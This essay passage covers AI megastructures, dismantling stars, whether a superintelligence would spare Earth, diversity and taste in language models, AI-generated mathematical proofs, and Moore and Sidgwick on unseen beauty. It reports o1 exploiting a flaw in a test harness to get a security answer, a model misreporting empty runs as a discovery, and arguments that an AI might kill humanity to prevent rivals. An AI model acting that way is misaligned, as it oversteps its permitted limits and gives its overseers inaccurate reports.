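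Another reason to dismantle a star is to save its fuel for later. A star burns whether or not an AI needs the energy yet, and any light the AI doesn't store is lost. Hydrogen is much easier to store than light. A ball of gas with less than about 8% of the Sun's mass never gets hot enough for steady fusion, so dividing the Sun into about fifteen pieces would stop the fusion and preserve the remaining hydrogen.

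The strength of this motive depends on how the AI can get energy. If fusion is its best source, every star that shines into empty space is burning the only fuel the AI can use. If it can get energy from black holes, letting a star shine for ten billion years loses less than a thousandth of the star's mass. For this reason, Sandberg and colleagues conclude that starlight is not a major waste. An AI that can use black holes has more to gain from eventually dismantling stars but less reason to hurry, so it might leave the night sky alone for a very long time. The civilization Beren describes hurries only in distant galaxies, because it has to send their energy home before the expansion of the universe puts home out of reach.

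One commenter on *On Eating the Sun* was baffled by how casually people discuss dismantling the Sun. The commenter argued that if humans stayed in power under anything like a democracy, most would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies, and nobody would dismantle the Sun unless something very bad had happened, such as the rise of a fanatical dictatorship. That seems right for humans, but it relies on an attachment to sunlit life that an AI may not have.

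### Waiting for the cold

Landauer's limit falls with temperature, and the universe is getting colder. The radiation left over from its early history is now at about 3 K. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will have cooled almost as far as it ever can, to less than 10<sup>−29</sup> K. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a joule could then erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can today. If so, the mass of the Earth would eventually support more computation than burning the whole observable universe would now.

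Under the aestivation hypothesis, advanced civilizations would gather their resources and then aestivate, which means sleeping through the hot season. This might explain why astronomers see no aliens. A program that can run backwards avoids Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, because it doesn't have to erase anything. But every computer makes occasional errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, so even a very careful civilization would eventually run out of energy.

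The full factor of 10<sup>30</sup> is probably out of reach. Below about 10<sup>−8</sup> K, quantum effects would cause more errors than heat would, and Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilization that worked at that temperature more realistic. It would have to wait about 270 billion years and would gain a factor of about 300 million. It would also have to work slowly to stay that cold. With the matter of a supercluster of galaxies, it would run on about ten billion watts, like one large power station today, for more than 10<sup>44</sup> years. Beren imagines something similar and compares the final machine to a laptop at the end of the universe.

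A visitor to a future like this would see very little. For hundreds of billions of years after the expansion, nothing would happen except that some automatic guards kept watch. Most of the stars could go on burning. Then, once it was dark, something would start to think, extremely slowly.

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that the case for waiting rests on a mistake. Charles Bennett helped found the theory of reversible computing, and Robin Hanson is the economist who wrote about ems. The three accept Landauer's formula but deny that a computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation. Suppose a civilization has a hot rock and a cold rock. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, the engine can erase bits, and the disorder from those bits can go into the cold rock. The number of bits the civilization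 can erase depends on how much disorder the two rocks can still absorb before they reach the same temperature, not on the temperature of outer space, so it gains nothing by waiting.

The universe is full of differences a civilization could use, such as those between hot and cold things. Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting makes sense, but only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference within it. They add that their model is simple and that a realistic account of an expanding universe could overturn both sides' conclusions.

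The reply is convincing for the present universe, since Sandberg and colleagues assume a store of energy that can do work but cannot absorb disorder. It also undercuts Beren's timetable, in which the long wait begins as soon as the energy is in storage. A civilization could start computing at once. It could also start carving moons, because Bennett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to "galactic-scale art projects" held back by friction. But the reply makes it no less likely that an AI would take stars apart. An efficient civilization would still want to control as much as it could, because light that escapes into space is energy it could have used, and even cold, inert matter could serve as a container for radiation.

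### What lasts and what is scaffolding

Most of the works described so far are a means to an AI's other goals. An efficient AI would scrap or recycle them once they had served their purpose, as masons take down scaffolding when a cathedral is finished.

| Work | What it is for | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for probes | Reaching other galaxies | A few hours to a few hundred thousand years |
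| Black hole power stations | Turning a galaxy's matter into energy | 1 to 2 billion years, if the AI is in a hurry |
| Swarm around a star | Power | Until the star burns out or the AI dismantles it |
| Energy stores | Supplying later activity | Up to about 10<sup>32</sup> years |
| Computers | Thinking, as an end or as a means | As long as there is energy and a use for thought |

Some of this scaffolding would last far longer than anything humans have made. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and a swarm around one of them might be worth repairing for that long. The energy stores might be the strangest structures. Beren's favourite is a cloud of antimatter, kept light years away from ordinary matter so that the two don't destroy each other. Machines made of ordinary matter could not touch the cloud, so it would need factories and computers made of antimatter.

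What remains at the end depends on the AI's final goal. If the goal is to compute something without end, the AI would keep its computers running until the energy was gone. If the goal is to make paperclips, the computers are only a means to it, so the AI would eventually turn them into paperclips too, along with the iron in the collectors. In *The Last Paperclip*, the probes eventually turn one another into paperclips for this reason.

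The AI's goal also affects what it builds. A black hole is an excellent power station for an AI that needs only energy, but it swallows most of the matter it is fed, and a paperclip maximizer needs matter. Fusing hydrogen into iron releases only about 0.9% of its mass as energy, but it leaves the AI with iron for paperclips. A paperclip maximizer's galaxy might therefore contain enormous fusion plants and few artificial black holes.

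### Whether Earth would keep its sunlight

Everything in these plans would be built from matter that already exists, and people care most about the Earth. Some opponents of AI regulation argue that the Solar System is so large that superintelligent AIs will have no need of the Earth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), compares this to expecting $77 from Bernard Arnault because he has $170 billion. That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion of his wealth, the same fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. Leaving a hole in the swarm to let light through to Earth would likewise leave the AI with slightly less of everything else it wanted.

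Without the hole in the swarm, the Earth might not get cold. A swarm closer to the Sun than the Earth would still have to radiate its waste heat, so the Earth would receive roughly as much energy as before, but as infrared. The sky would be dark and plants would die.

Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that humans could trade for sunlight. A country can gain by trading with a neighbour that is worse at producing everything, but this does not guarantee that the neighbour's work is worth more than the land the neighbour occupies. When cars arrived, many owners sold their horses to glue factories because the horses' labour no longer covered the cost of their hay. An AI would gain from trading sunlight to humans only if it got more in return than it could make with that sunlight itself.

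All this assumes that at least one AI wants the entire output of the Sun. Yudkowsky argues that companies keep training AIs to solve harder problems, and that AIs which solve hard problems don't stop at the first obstacle. His example is OpenAI's model o1, which was taking a computer security test when the machine it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the machine and got the answer from it. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a harder-working one to do its work. And if an AI ends up with a hundred wants, a little more energy will probably always help satisfy at least one of them.

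He says the comparison with Arnault shows only that the size of the Solar System does not protect anyone from an AI that doesn't care about them. If the AI did care, the size would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. This narrow argument seems correct, but people dispute whether AIs would be completely indifferent.

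*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'* describes a long debate on that question, which its author considers unresolved. Paul Christiano finds it plausible that AIs would be at least somewhat kind to humans, as humans are to animals. In the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's essay, several people thought that very slight concern would be enough for an AI to leave Earth some sunlight. In one commenter's improved version of the Arnault comparison, he has taken over your company, which earned $77 a year, and built it into an empire, and you ask him for a pension of $77 a year so that you won't starve. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree, though an AI might not.

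People in this debate often talk about an AI that gives humans one trillionth of its concern. Suppose it also gives them one trillionth of its energy. If the AI has only the Sun, humans get enough to power their bodies nearly 500 times over, but only about 0.2% of the sunlight that now reaches the Earth. If it has 100 billion stars like the Sun, they get more than 200 million times that sunlight. Slight concern is therefore ample if the AI plans to use the whole galaxy's energy, but it may not be enough if the AI is short of power in its first few decades.

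Sparing the Earth would also cause little delay. Commenters pointed out that more energy early on means faster probes, which could reach more stars before they move out of range. But leaving the Earth its share of sunlight would slow a six-hour launch by only about ten microseconds. Matter is a bigger consideration, because the ratio of the Earth's mass to the Sun's is thousands of times larger than the fraction of sunlight the Earth receives. Still, the first swarm would need only a little of Mercury or the asteroids, so an AI would have no pressing need to take the Earth apart to build it.

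Sparing the planet may take more than leaving a gap in the mirrors around the Sun. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than guarding against that. One LessWrong commenter distinguished caring a little from caring enough. An AI that values your survival at one dollar won't pay for a space habitat to move you into while its machines dismantle the Earth. Both problems would make sparing humanity harder, but an AI powerful enough to surround the Sun could also keep people from building rivals without killing them.

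A more worrying objection is that an AI's slight concern might be for the wrong thing. An AI could like there to be happy humans, other things being equal, but care far more about a particular pattern of activity in human brains, and fill the Earth with chips that imitate it. Another commenter asked why an AI that might have a trillionth of kindness might not also have a trillionth of pleasure in the suffering of its enemies. A reply to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'* made a related point about AIs that learn from human behaviour, noting that humans range from the Buddha to Stalin and that nearly all of them treat some people, and most animals, as if they don't matter.

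Those who expect the Earth to survive often compare it to a national park, which governments protect even though its timber could be sold. One commenter thought the Earth's share of the planets' mass was no larger than parks' share of the land. Another replied that parks tend to occupy land that was never very productive. The comparison works better for the sky than for the Earth. Bennett and colleagues hope that a civilization able to store most of the universe's matter for later would leave a few stars and supernovae as a "grand public art project". Keeping a thousand stars lit in a galaxy of 100 billion would take only one star in a hundred million, but as with Arnault's $77, somebody would still have to want to do it.

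## What today's AI systems show about variety and taste

Whether an AI would keep a few stars burning for their beauty depends on what it likes, and researchers can study only the likes and dislikes of present systems. Most of these are language models. Developers first train them to predict an enormous amount of text, then train them further to be useful assistants, a stage known as post-training. By default, these models repeat themselves and one another to a surprising degree, but in 2026 they also produced mathematics that experts found strange and new.

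### How alike their answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The largest group of answers compared time to a river. They also gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. Software scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

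Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This weakens the hope that having many AIs would be enough to make the future varied, since even a million AIs might have much the same ideas if they had learned from much the same text.

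These scores probably exaggerate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline. An answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a pickpocket score as fairly similar because they share a subject and a form. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, they found that 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

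Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models, collecting 9,000 answers across 12 topics. This time they had a language model record what each of the 750 answers about time compared it to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 85.1% of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor. The models made 37 different comparisons, but 26 of those appeared only in answers that offered several. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so other topics would look somewhat more varied.

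Neither study gave people the same task, and many people would probably say "river" too. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in model output, describes work that compared essays written by models with essays written by people. In both groups, each new essay added less variety to a growing collection, but the decline was faster for models.

### Why training narrows them, and how far people can undo it

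Post-training seems to cause part of the sameness. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites two studies from 2025. West and Potts found that models did worse after post-training on tasks that call for unpredictable answers, and Murthy and colleagues found that post-training reduced the variety of concepts in models' output. One likely reason is that developers train models on human ratings. Suppose that raters give the river metaphor 7.1 out of 10 on average and the pickpocket 7.0. Hardly anyone cares about the difference, but training that maximizes the average rating should produce the river every time. So the argument that optimization ends in repetition applies on a small scale even without superintelligence.

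Using models as judges could make this worse. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of a large set of answers, and the people often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. When they disagreed, models' scores matched the human ratings less well than usual. Models seem to apply a single standard of quality even when people's standards differ. If AIs decided which novels to publish or which cities to build, that single standard could narrow the results even if the AIs proposing the novels and cities were inventive.

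Researchers have had mixed success in restoring variety. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models by having them name words as unlike one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common in all three model families tested. The paper's method, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to encourage more varied thinking, reduced sameness by 2.4 to 6.3% in two tasks with longer answers. A rival method, which changes the model's activity while it runs, did about as well.

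An easier remedy is to change the instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this reliably made answers more varied, which makes sense because the models could already produce the rarer metaphors. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes training a model with labels that specify which of several kinds of good answer to give. It also mentions that AI agents that do scientific research benefit from exploring more widely. Companies that sell these agents therefore have an incentive to fix the problem even if they don't care about poetry. That fits the argument that a capable goal-seeker needs some variety, though only as much as the research requires.

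### What models do when left to themselves

Most of these experiments give the model a task, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also tried leaving the task out. The system card, or report, that it released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that had been told little more than that they had complete freedom.

In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They were warm and curious, and sometimes wrote stories together. Later they thanked each other profusely and turned to spiritual or poetic themes. By the thirtieth turn, most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words and emoji, and some sent almost blank messages. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per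 conversation. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations reach from many starting points. It had not deliberately trained Claude to behave this way. Even in tests where Claude had a specific job, about 13% of conversations reached this state within 50 turns.

A slight tendency could produce this result, because each copy reads the other's message and replies in kind. If each reply were 10% more rapturous than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as rapturous as the starting point. If the model instead had a slight fondness for tax law, two copies might end up on that subject just as reliably.

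These conversations offer some support to both sides. As people who expect AIs to inherit human wants would predict, the copies talked about philosophy, gratitude and poetry, which are much closer to human interests than paperclips are. But they nearly always ended up on the same topics, even though they were free to talk about anything. *Varieties of Doom* predicts that capable agents will have something like boredom to get them out of loops. If Claude Opus 4 had such a mechanism, it did not work in these conversations. An agent would need a better one to finish a long project.

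Anthropic also tested Claude's preferences by having it choose between two tasks at a time. Its choices depended most on whether a task was helpful or harmful, and it consistently avoided the harmful ones. It had a weaker preference for tasks that let it choose what to do over tasks with exact instructions. That preference would promote variety if Claude used its freedom in varied ways, but the conversations suggest that it may not.

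Neither test shows how strongly Claude wants anything. Claude didn't have to give up any other aim to talk about cosmic unity, because it had nothing else to do. If a model gave up part of its score on another task to read an unfamiliar book, that would be better evidence of a taste for novelty.

### Shared concepts without shared goals

The similarity between models extends beyond their wording. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that as AI models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they learn from different kinds of data.

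A model represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers. Researchers can compare two models by looking at which items each one places close together. They can't compare the lists directly, because the same position in two lists may mean different things. For example, a vision model might place a photograph of a harbour near photographs of ferries and lighthouses. If a language model trained only on text places the caption "a harbour" near the captions of the ferry and lighthouse photographs, then the two models organize these things in a similar way.

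Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more closely with vision models. But even the best pairs of language and vision models scored only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that two models always pick the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues were unsure whether that was high or low.

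Their explanation is that pictures and text are both traces of the same world. Many rough descriptions of that world are good enough for a crude model, but fewer are good enough for a model that has to do thousands of different tasks well. If this is right, even AIs built by strangers might have concepts such as "harbour", "friend" and "joke" that roughly correspond to ours.

This supports one part of the argument from human culture, that a goal such as friendship is easier to give to an AI that already has the concept. But representations become similar because of pressure to be accurate, and accuracy doesn't determine a system's goals. A conservationist and a logging company both need a good map of the forest, but for different purposes. When a Go program plays against a copy of itself, the two have the same concepts and opposite goals.

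The finding also suggests that a future full of AIs could have less variety than people might hope for in how minds see the world. If there is roughly one best way to represent the world and capable minds converge on it, they would see the world more alike as they improved, even if their goals remained as different as those of the conservationist and the loggers.

### Work that calls for judgment

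A mind can have humanlike concepts and still do dull work. The research group Epoch AI tested how well six models do real jobs by giving them tasks that its own staff do. The October 2026 round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it uses for employees, and a score of 100% meant that it could safely hand the task over to the model.

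*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but then produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs came back empty. It then reported the empty runs as an important discovery about those models' abilities.

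In November, Hong (2026) published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees.

In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. This difficulty and GPT-6 Astra's mistake about the empty runs seem to reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of curiosity, so we can infer little from them about how much a more capable model would explore.

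We should also be careful about treating Epoch AI's scores as measures of creativity, because it partly wanted work in its own style, and a wildly original chart would have failed too. Other users have been more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. It made a video with a twist ending in one attempt. He saw creativity, judgment and playfulness in it, and thought it was about as good as a human expert's work. But one good video is little evidence of variety, since nobody knows how similar a hundred others would have been.

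### How mathematicians received AI proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 new results in mathematics and related fields, many of them solutions to famous problems. Some came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out the next day that humans had apparently understood hardly any of the proofs yet.

One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can find even slightly better approximate answers than known methods do. Dana Moshkovitz, an expert on such problems, had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband reports her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She thought the proof was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work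 applied, and she had to ask an AI to assemble a clear statement of one important step from claims scattered throughout the text.

Her view of the mathematics was more mixed. The proof relies on a new code, which in this field is a way of writing out a solution so that someone can check it by reading only a few symbols. She called the code bizarre and "some alien craziness", unlike the ones experts already used, and suspected that a more natural code might also give a proof. But she also thought there was a lot to learn from "the aliens". The proof seemed ugly to her as an expert, but it did more than reuse existing ideas.

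People had a happier experience with the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a formula of limited complexity has yes-or-no inputs and its output varies substantially, at least one input must noticeably influence the output. In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof obtained with an unreleased Claude model. When Aaronson described it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he did not yet understand the proof himself, but other experts did, and four of them had already written an explanation that he called "beautiful-looking". He was praising the human explanation, so his compliment doesn't show that the AI had a sense of style. But people were able to explain the proof well within weeks, so it must contain ideas that they can grasp.

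Other AI proofs may be much harder to take in. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of that hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. The reported proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 20 months to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. Lean requires details that mathematicians usually leave out, so a proof this long might still contain a short and lovely idea.

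Sometimes the answer was more striking than the proof. Computer scientists have wondered since the late 1960s how quickly a computer can multiply two large square matrices (grids of numbers). For matrices with *n* rows, the school method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and many experts were confident that the best possible exponent was 2. In October, OpenAI's models used a completely new approach to find a method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November they proved that no method can do better. Aaronson found this so interesting that he titled his post about it *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). He had not expected anyone to prove that the exponent was above 2 much sooner than they solved P versus NP, the central open problem of his field.

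Different AI systems do not always produce the same proof, either. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no small circuit can compute the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant but is far harder to calculate. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different lower limits on the size of the circuit, so they must differ at least in some details. A hard problem may bring out more variety than a request for a metaphor, because a model can't solve it by giving the answer that most people would like.

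However, humans chose all of these problems. One of the October results slightly improved on a speed limit that had stood since the 1960s for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout science and engineering. Other things being equal, for an input of a trillion items, the new method saves less than a trillionth of the work. Mathematicians care about the result because they wanted to know whether the limit could be broken at all. An AI that cared only about efficiency would have had little reason to look for it, and the result does not show that a model would have done so without being asked. The proofs are strong evidence that AIs *can* make discoveries humans admire, but much weaker evidence that AIs would want to.

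An AI civilization could produce far more beautiful mathematics than ours and still exhaust a human visitor. Aaronson was awestruck by the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, but he was also disappointed that humans had not found it first, and tired by the endless supply of solutions. He wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest it all.

### Which of these traits would last

Developers can change most of the traits described here. Post-training reduced models' variety, and different instructions increase it. A company that wanted a model to strongly favor novelty could reward it for surprising answers, just as researchers have rewarded game-playing agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. Present models are therefore good evidence of what companies now reward, but weaker evidence of what AIs in general would be like.

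An AI that could redesign itself might also drop its present habits. Yudkowsky argues that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. By the same reasoning, such an AI would try to keep its final goals and change whatever got in their way. Comparing time to a river is probably just a habit, so an AI that wanted to write well would get rid of it. An AI that wanted to do good research would likewise learn to tell a faulty experiment from a discovery. But an AI might also drop traits that people would like it to keep. If a model is playful only because users enjoy it, it may stop once it no longer needs users.

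It would therefore help to know which of a model's tastes are final goals, but this is hard to tell from its behaviour alone. A model that writes poems because it loves poetry may produce the same poems as one that writes them because training rewarded it. The two would behave differently if writing poetry conflicted with something else they wanted, or if they could remove the taste from themselves, but today's models rarely face either situation.

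## Whether great works have value if nobody enjoys them

An AI with no taste for beauty might still surround a star with mirrors, because it needs the power. If it has no experiences and has outlived everyone who had them, nobody will ever admire the mirrors. Bostrom objected to a rich society without conscious members because nobody would benefit from its wealth. But some philosophers have thought a beautiful thing makes the universe slightly better just by existing.

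### Two worlds that nobody sees

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, denied that great works have value if nobody enjoys them. He argued that when people think carefully about the things they call good, they find that nothing is good except in relation to human life, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. He thought nobody would consider it rational to create beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. He accepted that artists may work without thinking about their audience, and that some people care more about the growth of knowledge than about who ends up knowing it. But he thought beauty and knowledge were worth seeking only because they make human lives happier or more excellent.

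Elsewhere in *Methods of Ethics*, he applies the same test to life itself. He values the "Desirable Consciousness" that usually comes with being alive, and sees nothing desirable in the mere existence of human bodies, even if they lasted for ever.

G. E. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, replied that he did think it rational to create beauty that nobody would see. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived or ever could live in either world, so nobody can enjoy the beauty of the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that people ought to do what they could to produce it rather than the ugly one.

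Moore's claim is modest, since he accepted that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it, and that in any real decision some effect on conscious beings would matter more than beauty. But Sidgwick had said that nothing is good apart from consciousness, so a single exception is enough to refute him. If beauty has some value when nobody is looking, it also adds some value beyond people's enjoyment when they are.

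Moore thought it almost impossible that anyone would ever face such a choice. People who set the goals of an AI that might outlast them come closer to facing it than anyone did in 1903. If they expected to leave behind machines but no minds, they could tell the machines to carve the asteroids into sculptures or leave them as rubble, and on Sidgwick's view they would have no reason to prefer either.

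Moore retreated in *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, writing that unseen beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, the claim about the two worlds was one of the most contested in the book. Moore implicitly gave it up in his *Ethics* (1912), where he held that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness.

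On an astronomical scale, it could matter whether unseen beauty has negligible value or none. Suppose one beautiful but unseen star system is worth a trillionth as much as one good human life. A galaxy of 100 billion such systems is then worth a tenth of a life. The fastest probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, and if all of them were like this one, their beauty would be worth 410 million lives. This assumes that the value adds up from one system to the next. Even then, leaving the galaxies unseen for their beauty would be a poor use of resources, since the light of a single star could support vastly more than 410 million people.

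### Real works and simulated ones

After his retreat, Moore still thought that affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful things were by far the greatest goods. He also thought it much better to admire a beautiful thing that really exists than to admire an imaginary one, and by more than the thing's own value could explain. He accounted for this with his principle of organic unities, which says that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. If a work is worth *a* by itself and someone's admiration is worth *b* by itself, the two together are worth

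*a* + *b* + *c*

where *c* belongs to the combination. A megastructure that nobody sees has only *a*, which is close to zero. A simulated megastructure with an admirer who takes it for real has only *b*.

Sidgwick rejected the idea behind *c*. He held that a mind's relations to real things have no value apart from the experiences that go with them. He appealed to readers' intuitions and to ordinary opinion, since he thought people praise knowledge and art roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. On his account, an AI that wanted to do good could give people simulated cathedrals the size of moons, using far less matter than real ones would need. On Moore's account, the AI would have a reason to build real ones, as long as somebody will look at them.

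The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Moore never treated achievement as good in itself, and that the economist John Maynard Keynes described Moore's ideals as "timeless, passionate states of contemplation and communion". Someone who does value achievement might admire an AI for taking Mercury apart, but would have to decide whether an AI that feels nothing can achieve anything in the sense they value.

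### Whether imagination smuggles in an observer

What Moore asks may be impossible. Imagining a sunset means imagining how it looks, and it looks that way only to somebody. George Berkeley used similar reasoning in 1713 to argue that nothing exists outside minds. In his dialogue, which *Bishop's Church* (2021) quotes, a character called Hylas claims that he can conceive of a house or tree existing independently of all minds. He then admits that this was an oversight, because he was conceiving of it in his own mind.

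This does not show that an unseen world is impossible. Nobody can name a whole number that nobody has ever named, but infinitely many such numbers exist. Wreen argues in *Berkeley's Master Argument* that Berkeley's reasoning is incoherent. Moore's readers can imagine an empty world without being in it.

The objection is stronger as a doubt about readers' reactions. Someone who pictures the mountains feels some of the pleasure of seeing them, and someone who pictures the filth feels some disgust, so their preference might only be about what to picture. One way to check is to use an example that gives them nothing specific to picture. Suppose that one of two sealed boxes will drift between the galaxies for ever, and all you know is that one contains something lovely and the other something hideous. If you don't care which box it is, your earlier preference probably depended on the pictures.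 If you still prefer the lovely one, you agree with Moore, though perhaps only enough to choose between otherwise equal options.

It is also unclear what would make an unseen world beautiful. Moore tells readers to fill it with whatever they most admire on Earth, but what humans admire in a sunset depends partly on human eyes. Many philosophers define beauty by how people respond, or how ideal observers would. The philosopher Louise Hanson points out that none of these accounts makes beauty fully independent of minds, even if the observers are hypothetical. Moore's own definition was similar, since he called a thing beautiful if contemplating it with admiration is good in itself.

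On accounts like these, a Dyson swarm that nobody sees can still be beautiful, because a suitable observer would enjoy it. But it is hard to say which observer is suitable, since the swarm would glow mainly in infrared, which humans can't see. The possibility of enjoyment also seems a weak reason to be glad that something exists. A delicious meal that nobody will ever eat does no one any good. Moore could have answered in 1903 that a mountain range, unlike a meal, has no purpose that goes unfulfilled when nobody enjoys it.

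In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky sides with Sidgwick and writes that a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be". His view seems more plausible, because Moore's beautiful world loses its appeal once we stop picturing ourselves in it. But this is an intuition, and someone who still cares about the sealed box has not made a logical mistake.

### Why huge machines impress people

People who imagine a Dyson swarm tend to be impressed, even if a swarm that nobody sees is worth nothing. One LessWrong commenter's reaction to Dyson spheres was "wow cool". Philosophers and historians have tried to explain such reactions.

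Immanuel Kant called the feeling the sublime. It can come from something too large to take in or from something so powerful that we would be helpless against it. Nobody can picture the 42 quadrillion mirrors of a Dyson swarm, but anyone can understand the number and think about infinity. Kant thought we take pleasure in discovering that our reason can go further than our imagination. According to Ryan's *The Physiological Sublime* (2001), he held that the sublime makes us aware of the "supremacy" of our rational faculties. To enjoy something powerful, we have to be safe from it. Times Higher Education's *Sublime interventions* cites Kant's remark that we can view an object as fearful without being afraid of it.

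On this account, the sublime is in the mind of the observer, so a swarm with no observers would be enormous but not sublime. People on Earth would probably not find it sublime either if it was about to take their sunlight. And if the AI that built the swarm could keep track of every mirror, it might never feel that the swarm was too large to take in, so it might be less capable of awe than a human visitor.

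The historian David Nye's book *American Technological Sublime* (1994) describes how people reacted to railways, the Brooklyn Bridge and the Hoover Dam. According to a blog post on The Frailest Thing, also titled *American Technological Sublime*, Nye was less interested in the philosopher alone with a natural wonder than in awe that many people feel together. In a passage reproduced in *An Unexpected Foray Into Awe* (2017), he argues that machines change what the awe is about. A great waterfall makes people feel weak beside nature, but a huge machine shows the power of particular human beings. The awe becomes a celebration of human reason, with a special place for engineers and inventors. It also separates those who understand and control machines from those who do not.

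In an AI-dominated future, humans would mostly not produce great works themselves. People who watched an AI dismantle Mercury could admire the AI, but could take credit only as parents do for a child. They might see the resulting swarm more as a natural wonder, like Niagara Falls, than as a human achievement, like the Hoover Dam. Aaronson had similarly mixed feelings about the AI proof of his conjecture.

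Technology can also be sublime without being large. The Institute for Advanced Study's *The (Bio)technological Sublime* suggests that the computer may be the most sublime technology of the twentieth century, because it can represent everything from atoms to organizations as data that can be recombined. So people might find something to admire even in an AI civilization of plain boxes, if they understood what the boxes were doing.

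However, awe does not imply approval. In *Sublime Disasters*, Nye quotes a witness to a great city fire who thought Niagara insignificant beside the "towering wall of whirling, seething, roaring flame." If people can be awed by the destruction of a city, their awe at an imagined future is poor evidence that it would be good.

### Beauty in fitness for a purpose

People also admire machines that are neither vast nor frightening. Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson's *Functional Beauty* (2008) explains part of this admiration as pleasure in how well suited a thing looks to its job. Wittingslow's *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* gives the example of a chef's knife, whose slightly curved blade is attractive partly because the shape is good for slicing. We would find the same features less attractive in a tool for another job.

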